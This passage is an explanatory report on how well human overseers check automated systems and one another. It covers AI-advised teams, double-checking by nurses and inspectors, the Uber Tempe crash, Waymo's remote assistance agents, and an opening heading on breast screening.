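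A second AI can add to the confusion. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), human teams answered questions with help from two AI systems. When both systems gave the same correct answer, teams that had started with a different answer switched to it 82 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 68 per cent. When both agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up their own correct answer in more than 10 per cent of cases. That figure counts only teams that started with the right answer, so it is not directly comparable with the 68 per cent for Chiang and colleagues' groups. Teams also made the opposite mistake, failing to adopt correct advice 64.5 per cent of the time when one AI backed their own wrong answer. They treated agreement as confirmation, which is reasonable only if the systems and the people tend to make different mistakes.

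Discussion does not necessarily make people rely more on AI. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulated a population of people who learn from one another whether to check an AI's answers. Contact between them produced a consensus that could be careful or careless, and over-reliance spread when feedback discouraged checking. The simulation shows only that this could happen, but pilots who skip a cross-check without penalty do receive feedback that discourages checking.

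The most encouraging evidence comes from professionals who had information the algorithm lacked. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial in a US child protection agency, where teams of about five social workers decide which reported families to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the teams could consult an algorithm that scored the child's risk of removal to foster care from 1 to 20. Those children later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

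The teams did not simply follow the scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the algorithm drew their attention to things it did not take into account, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. Typically, one member looked up records while another wrote down the main points, whereas the members of Skitka's pairs and the chatroom groups had all looked at the same thing. Fairness improved more in larger teams, but since every case went to a team, the trial can't show how a lone social worker would have done.

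### Keeping the second person away from the advice

If people who receive the same AI advice tend to make the same mistakes as the AI, one remedy is to withhold the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied an arrangement in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The study simulated these trios using ten existing datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos, and compared their results with those of people who received the AI's advice in the usual way.

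The separate judgments did better on all ten sets, by an average of about 4.5 percentage points. The gain came from accepting the AI's correct answers more often. When the AI was right and the person had disagreed with it, tiebreakers sided with the AI 71 per cent of the time, while people who saw its advice switched to its answer only 34 per cent of the time. Tiebreakers were worse at catching the AI's errors, rejecting a wrong answer only 47 per cent of the time. People who had the right answer and then saw wrong advice kept their answer 80 per cent of the time.

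In a hundred cases, the AI was right in about 21 disagreements and wrong in about 13. The tiebreakers would settle about 15 of the 21 and 6 of the 13 correctly, a total of 21. People with advice would get about 7 and 10 right, a total of 17 or 18. The tiebreakers do better overall because the AI was right in most of the disagreements. But where an overseer's main job is to stop the AI's rare mistakes, the person who had made up their mind before the advice arrived would do better, catching about 10 of the 13 mistakes rather than 6.

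The 47 per cent also shows that separating people from the AI does not guarantee independent checks. These tiebreakers never saw the AI's answer, but they still did much worse on the cases it got wrong, presumably because those cases were hard for people too. When the first person and the AI made the same mistake, no tiebreaker saw the case.

### Appointing someone to disagree

Another remedy is to assign one member of the group to argue against whatever the others conclude. But *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research indicating that people who have to argue for something they do not believe often raise weak objections that do not persuade their colleagues.

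An AI model can play devil's advocate instead, which spares a junior member the awkwardness of contradicting a senior one. The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which an AI devil's advocate challenged groups as they made predictions about risk. Under some conditions, the groups examined the information more carefully and made better decisions.

A standing objector challenges sound conclusions as well as bad ones. Unless the objections raise something the group overlooked, they may only make people less willing to accept any advice. That would be the opposite of what happened in Chiang and colleagues' groups, but people would be no better at telling good advice from bad. To find out, an experiment would have to count both the correct and the wrong answers that groups abandon when challenged.

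## Checking work that a colleague or a robot has already checked

A second checker often starts after the first has finished. Factory inspectors receive parts that a machine has already scanned, and nurses look over syringes that colleagues have filled. Since at least 2007, psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin have studied how well people check work when they know that another person or a machine is checking it too.

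Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students search pictures of 320 circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. Twenty-two worked alone. The other 20 received boards that a robot arm appeared to have inspected already, with a red mark around each defect. They had watched the arm move a webcam over a tray of boards, and they could hear it working behind a partition. The researchers had chosen the marks, and the robot had not inspected any of the boards.

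The boards came in four sets of 80, with 24 defects in each set. The robot's marks covered every defect in the first three sets and all but five in the last, so it seemed to catch about 95 per cent. Students working after the robot had nothing new to find for about an hour, which leaves only the last set for comparison. They found an average of 3.3 of the five unmarked defects, compared with 4.2 for students working alone.

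Yet both groups seemed to search equally hard. Each picture was blurred except inside a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the computer could record where students looked and for how long. Both groups uncovered roughly nine tenths of each board and spent about 19 seconds on each board in the first set and 11 seconds in the last. Both also reported putting in a lot of effort and feeling responsible for the task.

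Students could move the square over a crack without paying enough attention to recognise it, and the mouse could not measure their attention. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch suggest that students working after the robot went through the routine of searching but thought less about what they saw. They cite a 2012 experiment in which people using an automated assistant opened the readings that would have exposed its error, but missed the error and did not know afterwards what the readings had been. In a 2007 study, most pilots looked at the display of autopilot modes without noticing that the active mode was wrong for the situation. The crew of Asiana flight 214 may have done the same.

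The evidence for the difference of nearly one defect in five is not very strong. The reported p-value of 0.029 fits a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.06. The students' extra misses also mattered less than the averages suggest. If they left the robot's marks in place, they and the robot together found about 22 of the 24 defects in the last set, or 93 per cent, while students working alone found about 80 per cent over the whole session. A factory manager would be right to prefer the combination, but might not notice that the human inspector had become worse at finding defects.

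### Good partners and bad ones

The same research group had already studied people who shared a checking job with another person. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) put 36 people in charge of a simulated chemical plant. An automated system diagnosed the state of a reaction chamber 144 times, and participants could verify each diagnosis by opening two readings. They also had to do sums and exchange coolant at the same time.

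People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses. Those who shared the checking with a partner at the next desk checked only 85 each, a quarter fewer, much as Domeinski and colleagues had found in 2007. Together, partners covered 125, not significantly more than one person alone. If both had checked as often as the solo workers, and independently, they would have covered about 137. Most of the pairs' advantage came in the first eight minutes, because after that solo workers checked slightly more and paired workers slightly less.

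The automation in that experiment never failed, so the experiment measured people's checking but not their ability to catch failures. Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, measured both. People who shared the job found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs' combined results were no better than one person's. But when the researchers promised participants feedback on their individual performance, each checked about as well as a solo worker, and the pairs did better than individuals. Manzey, Boehme and Schöbel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, had also found that expecting individual feedback reduced the loafing.

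All these partners worked side by side. In a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey, summarised in the circuit-board paper, people checked the quality of chemical products that a partner who made almost no mistakes had already checked. Over time they checked less often and missed more of the partner's errors than people who did the whole job alone.

A weak partner can make people check more carefully, which psychologists call social compensation. *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016) describes a study by Marold in which people monitored automation more carefully after hearing that their partner might be slacking. The extra care protects the result only if the second checker has judged the partner correctly.

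Bertović's own experiments show that people do not always put in less effort when they have a good partner. Participants, most of them trainee inspectors, examined ultrasonic images of copper canisters designed to hold spent nuclear fuel. They worked just as hard when they believed someone would check after them as when they believed they were alone. In another experiment, second checkers who were told that their predecessor was more experienced did better than those who were told nothing, contrary to Bertović's prediction. Participants in the chemical-products study, by contrast, had seen how rarely their partner made mistakes. Checking a partner's work for an hour without finding an error may be more persuasive than being told about the partner's experience.

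The evidence on robots is mixed too. In *Social Loafing with Robots* (Onnasch and Panayotidis, 2020), people with a human or robot partner packed coloured cotton balls into gift bags, working either separately or jointly. They packed the same number of bags with the same accuracy in every arrangement, although those working jointly with the robot reported the least effort. But each packed bag adds to the total whatever the partner does, while a second inspection helps only when the first missed a defect. Participants also rated the robot's work below the human partner's, so they had less reason to leave the job to it.

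### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of an Australian children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records to find errors.

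The researchers called a check independent if the second nurse reached an answer without help from the first, and primed if the first nurse shared information that might influence the second. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) quotes a medication safety officer's example of priming, which is asking "can you check this morphine?" rather than "what is this?"

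Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses made 3,296 primed checks and only 36 independent ones, and skipped or failed to complete the other 231. Patient Safety Solutions, which publishes a newsletter on hospital errors, reports 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 of the rest. Researchers commonly count any departure from the prescription or the instructions for giving a medicine as an error. According to Halligan and colleagues, 72 per cent of medication errors do no harm, so these rates do not mean that most children came to harm.

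After adjusting for other differences between the doses, Westbrook and colleagues estimated that a required double check lowered the odds of an error by 11 per cent. The margin of uncertainty ran from a 35 per cent reduction to a 21 per cent increase, partly because nurses had skipped or cut short so few checks. The study therefore provides no evidence that primed checks are worth the 6.4 minutes each one took, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit. It included only 36 independent checks, too few to learn much about whether those work.

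When the rules did not require a second check, nurses still requested one for 416 of 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for those doses. Patient Safety Solutions notes that these checks were almost as rarely independent, so independence can't explain the difference. A nurse who asks for help because something looks odd may get a more attentive answer than one who needs a signature. Or careful nurses may both ask for checks more often and make fewer mistakes.

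Simulations show how a check can fail even when it takes place. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, teams made 29 ordering or preparation errors that a double check could still have stopped, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the two nurses had checked the step that was wrong but missed the mistake, much like the students who uncovered a crack without recognising it.

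Reviews of the wider research have not settled whether double checking reduces errors. Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara (2012), in *Double checking the administration of medicines*, found too little evidence to support or refute the practice. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reached much the same conclusion from 13 studies. Only three were of good quality, and only one of those linked double checks to fewer errors. None measured harm to patients. McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, found nine studies outside healthcare, on tasks from aviation to proofreading. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of them.

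Double-checking may take a lot of time even when it prevents errors. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 double-checked doses and 2.98 per 1,000 single-checked ones. At that rate, preventing one error would take about 1,160 double checks, or more than 120 hours at 6.4 minutes each.

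The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, defends the practice in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*. It has a point, because only three of the 13 studies that Koyama and colleagues reviewed reported whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones. The reviews give hospitals good reason to doubt the checks nurses usually make, but much less reason to doubt those the policies describe.

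### What barcode scanning takes over

*Double Checks Don't Do It Again* (Patient Safety Solutions, 2024) summarises a study by Konwinski and colleagues, published the same year, of 37,968 doses of high-risk medicines in one children's intensive care unit. The study compared single checks with double checks that the unit's policy called independent. Double checks did not reduce reported medication errors, deaths or the length of hospital stays. They took 9.7 minutes on average, against just under two for a single check, and much of that time went on finding a second nurse while the first nurse's computer stayed locked. The study counted only reported errors, so it omits those that nobody noticed.

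Patient Safety Solutions suspects that technology had already done much of the second nurse's job. When a nurse scans the medicine and the patient's wristband, the computer compares both with the order, so a second nurse who checks the label against the order is largely repeating the scan. Software also calculates doses from the child's weight.

But a scan cannot reveal a mistake in the order itself. In an example from Patient Safety Solutions, a doctor ordered 100 units of insulin for a patient who needed 10. The nurse scanned the medicine and the wristband, and everything matched. She began to doubt the dose only after giving the injection, then tested the patient's blood sugar and treated the overdose. If someone enters a child's weight in pounds as kilograms, the software will calculate 2.2 times the correct dose, and the medicine will still match the order when scanned.

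Scanning therefore leaves people with the harder part of the check, deciding whether the order makes sense for this patient. *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) found that people were more accurate at matching items than at analysing and combining information. A hospital that introduces scanners can't assume that its nurses will spot an implausible dose as reliably as they spotted a wrong label.

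### Why a second check weakens

A second checker may make less effort because somebody else shares the responsibility, or may reasonably trust a first checker who is nearly always right. There may also be so few errors left that the second checker stops expecting any. Any of these could lead the second checker to miss the same defect.

Halligan and colleagues cite research by Schwappach and colleagues in which nurses found a co-worker's check reassuring because it reduced their burden of responsibility. A medication safety officer in Halligan and colleagues' survey worried that each nurse relies more on the other's check than on their own.

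The chemical-plant experiments isolate the effect of shared responsibility fairly well, because solo and paired workers monitored the same automation, with equally rare errors, and partners could not see each other's screens. In the 2018 experiment, the promise of feedback restored people's checking even though they still had a partner. The test would have been stronger with a group of solo workers who also expected feedback, since the promise might make anybody work harder. Marold also found that people take account of how good they think their partner is.

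The circuit-board experiment can't separate the three causes. Students working after the robot shared the job with it, had seen it mark 72 defects without a miss, and had found nothing themselves for an hour. In the last set they had five unmarked defects to find, while the solo students had 24. Researchers could separate the causes by changing one thing at a time:

| Cause to test | What to change | What to keep the same |
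|---|---|---|
| Shared responsibility | Whether checkers expect feedback on their own misses | The boards, the marks and the robot |
| Trust in the first checker | What checkers hear about the robot's past accuracy | The boards, the marks and the promised feedback |
| Few errors left | How many defects the boards contain | Everyone works alone, with no marks |

In the last of these tests, some people would work alone on boards with no defects in the first three sets and five in the fourth. If they found only about 3.3 of the five, the rarity of defects alone would explain the drop. If they found 4.2, the robot's involvement would help explain it.

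What an employer should do depends on why the second checker misses errors. Feedback might restore effort that people withhold because they share the job, but it may do little for a tired inspector who has not seen a defect all morning. Trusting a good first checker saves time on most days, but it becomes dangerous when that checker is unwell or meets an unfamiliar kind of error.

### Remedies

Hiding the first result prevents the second checker from simply agreeing with it. McMullan, Aryal and colleagues had 198 people work in pairs to look for misrouted trains, and independent checking was more accurate than collaborative checking. This supports hiding the first result if two people are going to check anyway, but it doesn't support the decision to use two checkers. German nuclear rules require separate manual ultrasonic tests of some reactor components, one by the plant owner and one by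 an authorised inspector. Bertović reports that the two inspectors work without seeing each other's results, but often know each other and have probably seen the results of earlier inspections.

But hiding results does not prevent loafing. The partners in the simulated chemical plant couldn't see each other's results, and they still checked less than people working alone. Hiding results is also hard to do on a ward. Halligan and colleagues found that the medicines policies of 52 out of 82 English hospital trusts asked for an independent check, but only 21 explained how to do one or why independence mattered.

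Individual feedback has the best experimental support, from the studies of 2013 and 2018. But Skitka's research group found no significant effect when it made pilots accountable for their performance. Pilots in a simulator may already have expected someone to judge them individually, whereas the Berlin participants who loafed believed that only the team's result would count. Hospitals would struggle to give such feedback because they rarely know which errors a nurse has missed. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed attempts to improve double checks with reminders, training, feedback and barcode-supported audits. These attempts got more nurses to do the checks, though the evaluations were limited. But doing more checks is not enough, since the nurses Westbrook and colleagues observed completed over 93 per cent of the required checks with no clear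 reduction in errors.

Planted errors would show what checkers miss. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* cites a 2001 study by Grasha and colleagues, who put artificial errors into medication carts and sample pharmacy orders. Independent checks caught 95 per cent of them, regardless of workload or time on shift. In the simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, which also used planted errors, hospital staff carried out a median of only one of the seven steps in a double check. Neither study tested whether planting errors regularly makes people better at catching real ones. It might, since errors would become less rare and checkers could learn what they had missed, but a hospital would have to ensure that no planted error reached a patient.

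Naming who is responsible for the final check at least makes clear what a signature means. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration* describes an English trust where, under the policy, the second signature was meant to confirm the patient, the drug and the pump settings. Nurses there thought it covered only the contents of the bag or syringe. Two nurses could therefore sign for an infusion with the pump set to the wrong rate, although the second had never looked at the pump.

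An Australian hospital went further and let one registered nurse check medicines that had previously needed two. According to *Medication safety in acute care in Australia*, staff reported four errors in seven months, compared with five in the same months of the previous year. Those numbers are far too small to show that the change was safe. The much larger study by Konwinski and colleagues also found no increase in reported errors with single checks, and its nurses' support for single checking rose from 59 to 94 per cent.

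Emergency departments have tried keeping two nurses but designating one as the checker. *Barriers and Facilitators for Medication Safety in Emergency Care* (2026) reports interviews with 15 designated checkers and 11 of the nurses whose work they checked. Interviewees thought the arrangement protected patients and that a quiet area would make the checks easier. Nobody has yet shown that a designated checker catches more errors than a nearby colleague, but having one would save the average of 7.5 minutes that nurses in Konwinski's unit spent looking for someone to check their work.

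## Uber's test car in Tempe and the remote staff of driverless taxis

In September and October 2017, Uber cut the number of overseers in each of its self-driving test cars from two to one. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of those cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The only person in the car had been looking down until about a second before the crash.

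The cars were Volvo XC90s to which Uber had added sensors and its own driving software. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how two operators had divided the work. One sat behind the wheel, watched the road and took over if necessary. The other, called the event tagger, sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted anything unusual. The event tagger could also see the road but wasn't responsible for taking control.

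Uber then installed a tablet that simplified tagging and gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel, which it said allowed it to run more test cars. The operator had to keep her hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, watch the road and the software, and tag events on the tablet, which sometimes required looking away from the road. The woman in the Tempe car had first trained as an event tagger and switched to the single-operator role on 25 October. By the night of the crash, she had completed the route 73 times with the software driving.

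### From detection to impact

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| about 6 | The operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classed her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software classed her as an unknown object that was standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The label switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
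| 2.6 | The software classed her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classed her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classed her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, and held back the brakes for one second |
| about 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounded as the software began a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator started steering left, at 39 mph |

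The software used an object's type and past movement to predict where it would go. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the record of past movement, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object that was standing still or travelling along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for this.

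Uber designed the software not to brake hard even when it predicted a collision, because the company feared that false alarms would cause violent braking. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt increase in braking, the software waited one second while it rechecked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. The car gave the operator no signal that this second had begun. If braking within the limits still couldn't prevent the collision, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, but it would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

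The tight limits on braking reduced the effect of the wait. When the wait began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and doing 43 mph. If the software had started braking at once within those limits, the car would still have hit her at 30 mph or more, because the braking could build up only gradually. With the quicker build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph.

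The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and begun braking 1.4 seconds before. The simulated car missed her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, restaged the crash with a dummy, a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

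Uber switched off Volvo's system, removing a check that did not depend on how Uber's own software labeled objects and leaving only the operator to respond in an emergency.

### What the cabin camera recorded

The car was moving for 31.5 minutes on public roads before the crash, and the operator spent 34 per cent of that time looking towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came during her first lap, on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash and that her own phone was in her purse. But the tablet recorded no input from her at that time, and her phone account had been streaming a television show for the whole trip.

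An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. The car came out of a bend 243 feet and 3.9 seconds before impact, with a clear view of Herzberg under the street lights. The NTSB estimated that the car could have stopped in time if the driver had braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds. Police found that an officer could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away, but that officer was driving at 5 mph and looking for the stand-in.

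The NTSB calls the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, its term for monitoring an automated system too little, usually because the system rarely fails. Automation complacency is close to automation bias, and here it resulted in an omission error. Streaming a show is a more deliberate lapse than failing to notice a changed word on a cockpit display, though 73 laps monitoring software that mostly drove well would make almost anyone less watchful.

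Every trip was recorded on video, so managers could have seen what she was doing. Uber told investigators that it checked the videos infrequently, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its checks found 18 operators who had broken the phone ban. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Because the checks mostly followed reports, they don't show how common phone use was. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed this operator's videos, and she had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

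### What a second operator could have done

In the NTSB's view, a second operator can spot a hazard, act to prevent a crash and remind the driver of her duties. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two operators.

It is doubtful that a passenger's last-second warning would have prevented the collision. If a passenger had looked up as the car left the bend, taken one second to recognise Herzberg and then shouted, the driver would have had 0.9 seconds to look up, understand and brake fully. That is barely enough time, although braking slightly late would still have reduced the impact speed. A passenger typing notes on a laptop might have seen nothing, like the co-pilots in Skitka's experiment who were busy with multiplication.

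A second person would probably have helped more by making the distraction less likely. An operator would find it harder to watch television for half an hour beside a colleague when their employer encourages staff to report one another. Removing the second operator also weakened the video checks, because nobody else was in the car to report a distracted operator. None of this is certain, since colleagues can tolerate each other's bad habits, and nobody has published crash rates for Uber's cars with one operator and with two.

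Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed that December in Pittsburgh, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. It put two people back in each car. The passenger tagged events and was also explicitly responsible for monitoring the road and the software, a duty the old event tagger had not had in the same form. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, ended the one-second wait and changed the software to expect people crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber made all these changes together, so its later record can't show how much the second person contributed.

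### Who took the blame

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone had distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, possibly with her judgment impaired by drugs.

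The NTSB's chairman told the US Senate that the federal government traditionally controls vehicle safety while the states monitor drivers (Sumwalt, 2019, *Highly Automated Vehicles*). That division suited ordinary cars, but in a test car it may not be obvious whether the computer or the human is in control.

The NTSB does not assign legal fault. In March 2019, the Arizona prosecutor who reviewed the case found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

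The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already described this kind of outcome in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technological system and those behind it.

Tempe is an awkward example because the operator had a good deal of control. She could brake or steer at any moment, and Uber had trained her to look out for jaywalkers. Applying the idea to everyone who sits beside an automated agent would excuse people who don't do their job. It better fits an overseer who watches the road faithfully and gets 0.2 seconds' warning of something only the sensors could have detected.

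But the operator's fault doesn't excuse Uber. The company gave one person a task that people are known to do badly, and seldom checked the footage from a camera that could have shown her failing at it. She and Uber can both be fully responsible if, as Baum and colleagues argue, responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided. Elish's idea still describes the legal result fairly well, since only the operator was convicted.

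### Choice and felt responsibility

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how much control an overseer needs to feel responsible. Each of 274 people monitored a delivery drone in ten short videos. In every video the drone got into trouble, such as bad weather, and a sound signalled that the participant had to take over. Ten seconds later, the screen listed six actions, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

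An AI system appeared to grey out the unsafe actions, leaving participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. A correct action was available in each of the first nine videos, but every action in the tenth led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure. Participants then rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

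People with one action to choose from felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and felt they had done less to cause the crash and knew less about it. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly. A second action was apparently enough to preserve the feeling of responsibility, even though none of the actions could have prevented the crash. People could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions.

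The ratings do not clearly show that anyone else was held more responsible instead. Ratings of the AI's developer did not differ between groups. The paper's abstract reports no change for the AI either, but its results section reports a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups.

Only the group with one action made better decisions, and that group had almost nothing to decide. Faas and colleagues therefore ask whether such a system needs a human overseer. They also warn designers against adding pseudo-choices, options that make overseers feel responsible without letting them prevent harm. The participants were not trained overseers and no real drone was at risk, so real overseers may feel more or less responsible than they did. The study also can't show whether people who feel more responsible look more carefully.

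### Remote staff who look when a car asks

Waymo's taxis have no operator on board, and nobody monitors them continuously remotely. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that about half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines.

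Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026) sets out what these agents may do. When a car sends a request, an agent can answer a question about the scene, check whether the car is empty or clean, or suggest a path around an obstacle. Agents cannot steer, brake or accelerate. The software stays in control while it waits, usually for a matter of seconds, and can use or reject the answer. It resolves most requests itself before an answer arrives.

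The closest thing to remote driving is a tool that lets a specially trained agent in the United States prompt a car stopped on a fast road to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph. By February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. The same team deals with collisions, the police and towing. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The student reported minor injuries.

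Remote agents therefore provide only limited oversight. They have no duty to look until a car sends a request, so they can catch a mistake only if the software has flagged some uncertainty. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, Uber's software had a planned path that avoided Herzberg. Even with a remote agent available, the same software might have had no reason to send a request before then, and an answer would have come too late. Waymo relies entirely on the car, not its remote agents, to prevent collisions.

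The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a remote agent's error on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. A remote agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt.

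In this incident the machine followed a person's wrong advice, the reverse of the usual commission error. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo's software is designed to reject an unsafe path, but a wrong answer to a factual question is harder to reject because the car sends such questions when its software is unsure of the answer.

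Markey's office also objects to Waymo's use of agents abroad, who need a local driving licence but not an American one, and whose connection to the cars is slower. But the agent in the school bus case was in Michigan. Being abroad adds a tenth of a second of delay each way, which matters little when an answer takes seconds and nobody is driving remotely. A more useful safeguard might be to have a second agent answer the same question without seeing the first answer. A car waiting behind a school bus has time for that, though it would double the number of answers the staff must give.

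### When many cars ask at once

Staff numbers became a problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion.

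Officials told a later city hearing that at least three Waymo cars had got in the way of emergency services as a result, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo apologised and said the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency crews.

If 1,000 cars ask for help at the same moment and 70 agents each take 30 seconds per answer, the last car waits about seven minutes. On an ordinary day, requests have unrelated causes and arrive at different times, so 70 agents may be plenty. A power cut gives every car in the area the same reason to ask, and here it made the cars need help at the same time, much as shared causes make human checkers fail together.

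Faster answers from remote staff may not be enough once the cars have stopped. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis and argued that such a jam may be hard to clear if remote staff treat every car separately. During the blackout, Waymo eventually had its cars pull over and park so that it could bring them back in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. It then updated the software to give the cars more information about regional power cuts, which should reduce the number of requests to remote staff. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported.

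Outsiders can't judge whether 70 agents are enough, because Waymo won't disclose how often its cars request help. Neither will the six other companies that Markey questioned, including Tesla, whose remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph. Waymo calls the figures trade secrets and argues that raw counts would mislead, since its cars resolve most requests on their own. It could avoid that problem by publishing how many requests lead to human advice that changes what the car does, and how long cars wait on the worst days.

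### Waymo's safety figures

Waymo reported in its letter to Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars were in 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. That count would not include the school bus incident in Austin or the delayed ambulance in San Francisco.

The cars can be much safer than human drivers by that measure and still warrant investigation. In October 2025, the federal road safety regulator began examining reports that Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses. That December, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars to update their software, according to the NTSB. A month later, the car in Austin still drove past a bus after an agent gave it a wrong answer.

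## Two radiologists and an algorithm in breast screening

Researchers have counted what a second reader finds in breast screening, and more recently what AI finds, whereas nobody knows how many crashes a second operator would have prevented in Uber's cars. Screening offers women without symptoms a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every 18 months to two years in Sweden and every three years in Britain. The readers, mostly radiologists, decide which women to recall for further tests. Nearly all the images they see are normal, and about six women in a thousand turn out to have cancer.

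### Two readers and a discussion

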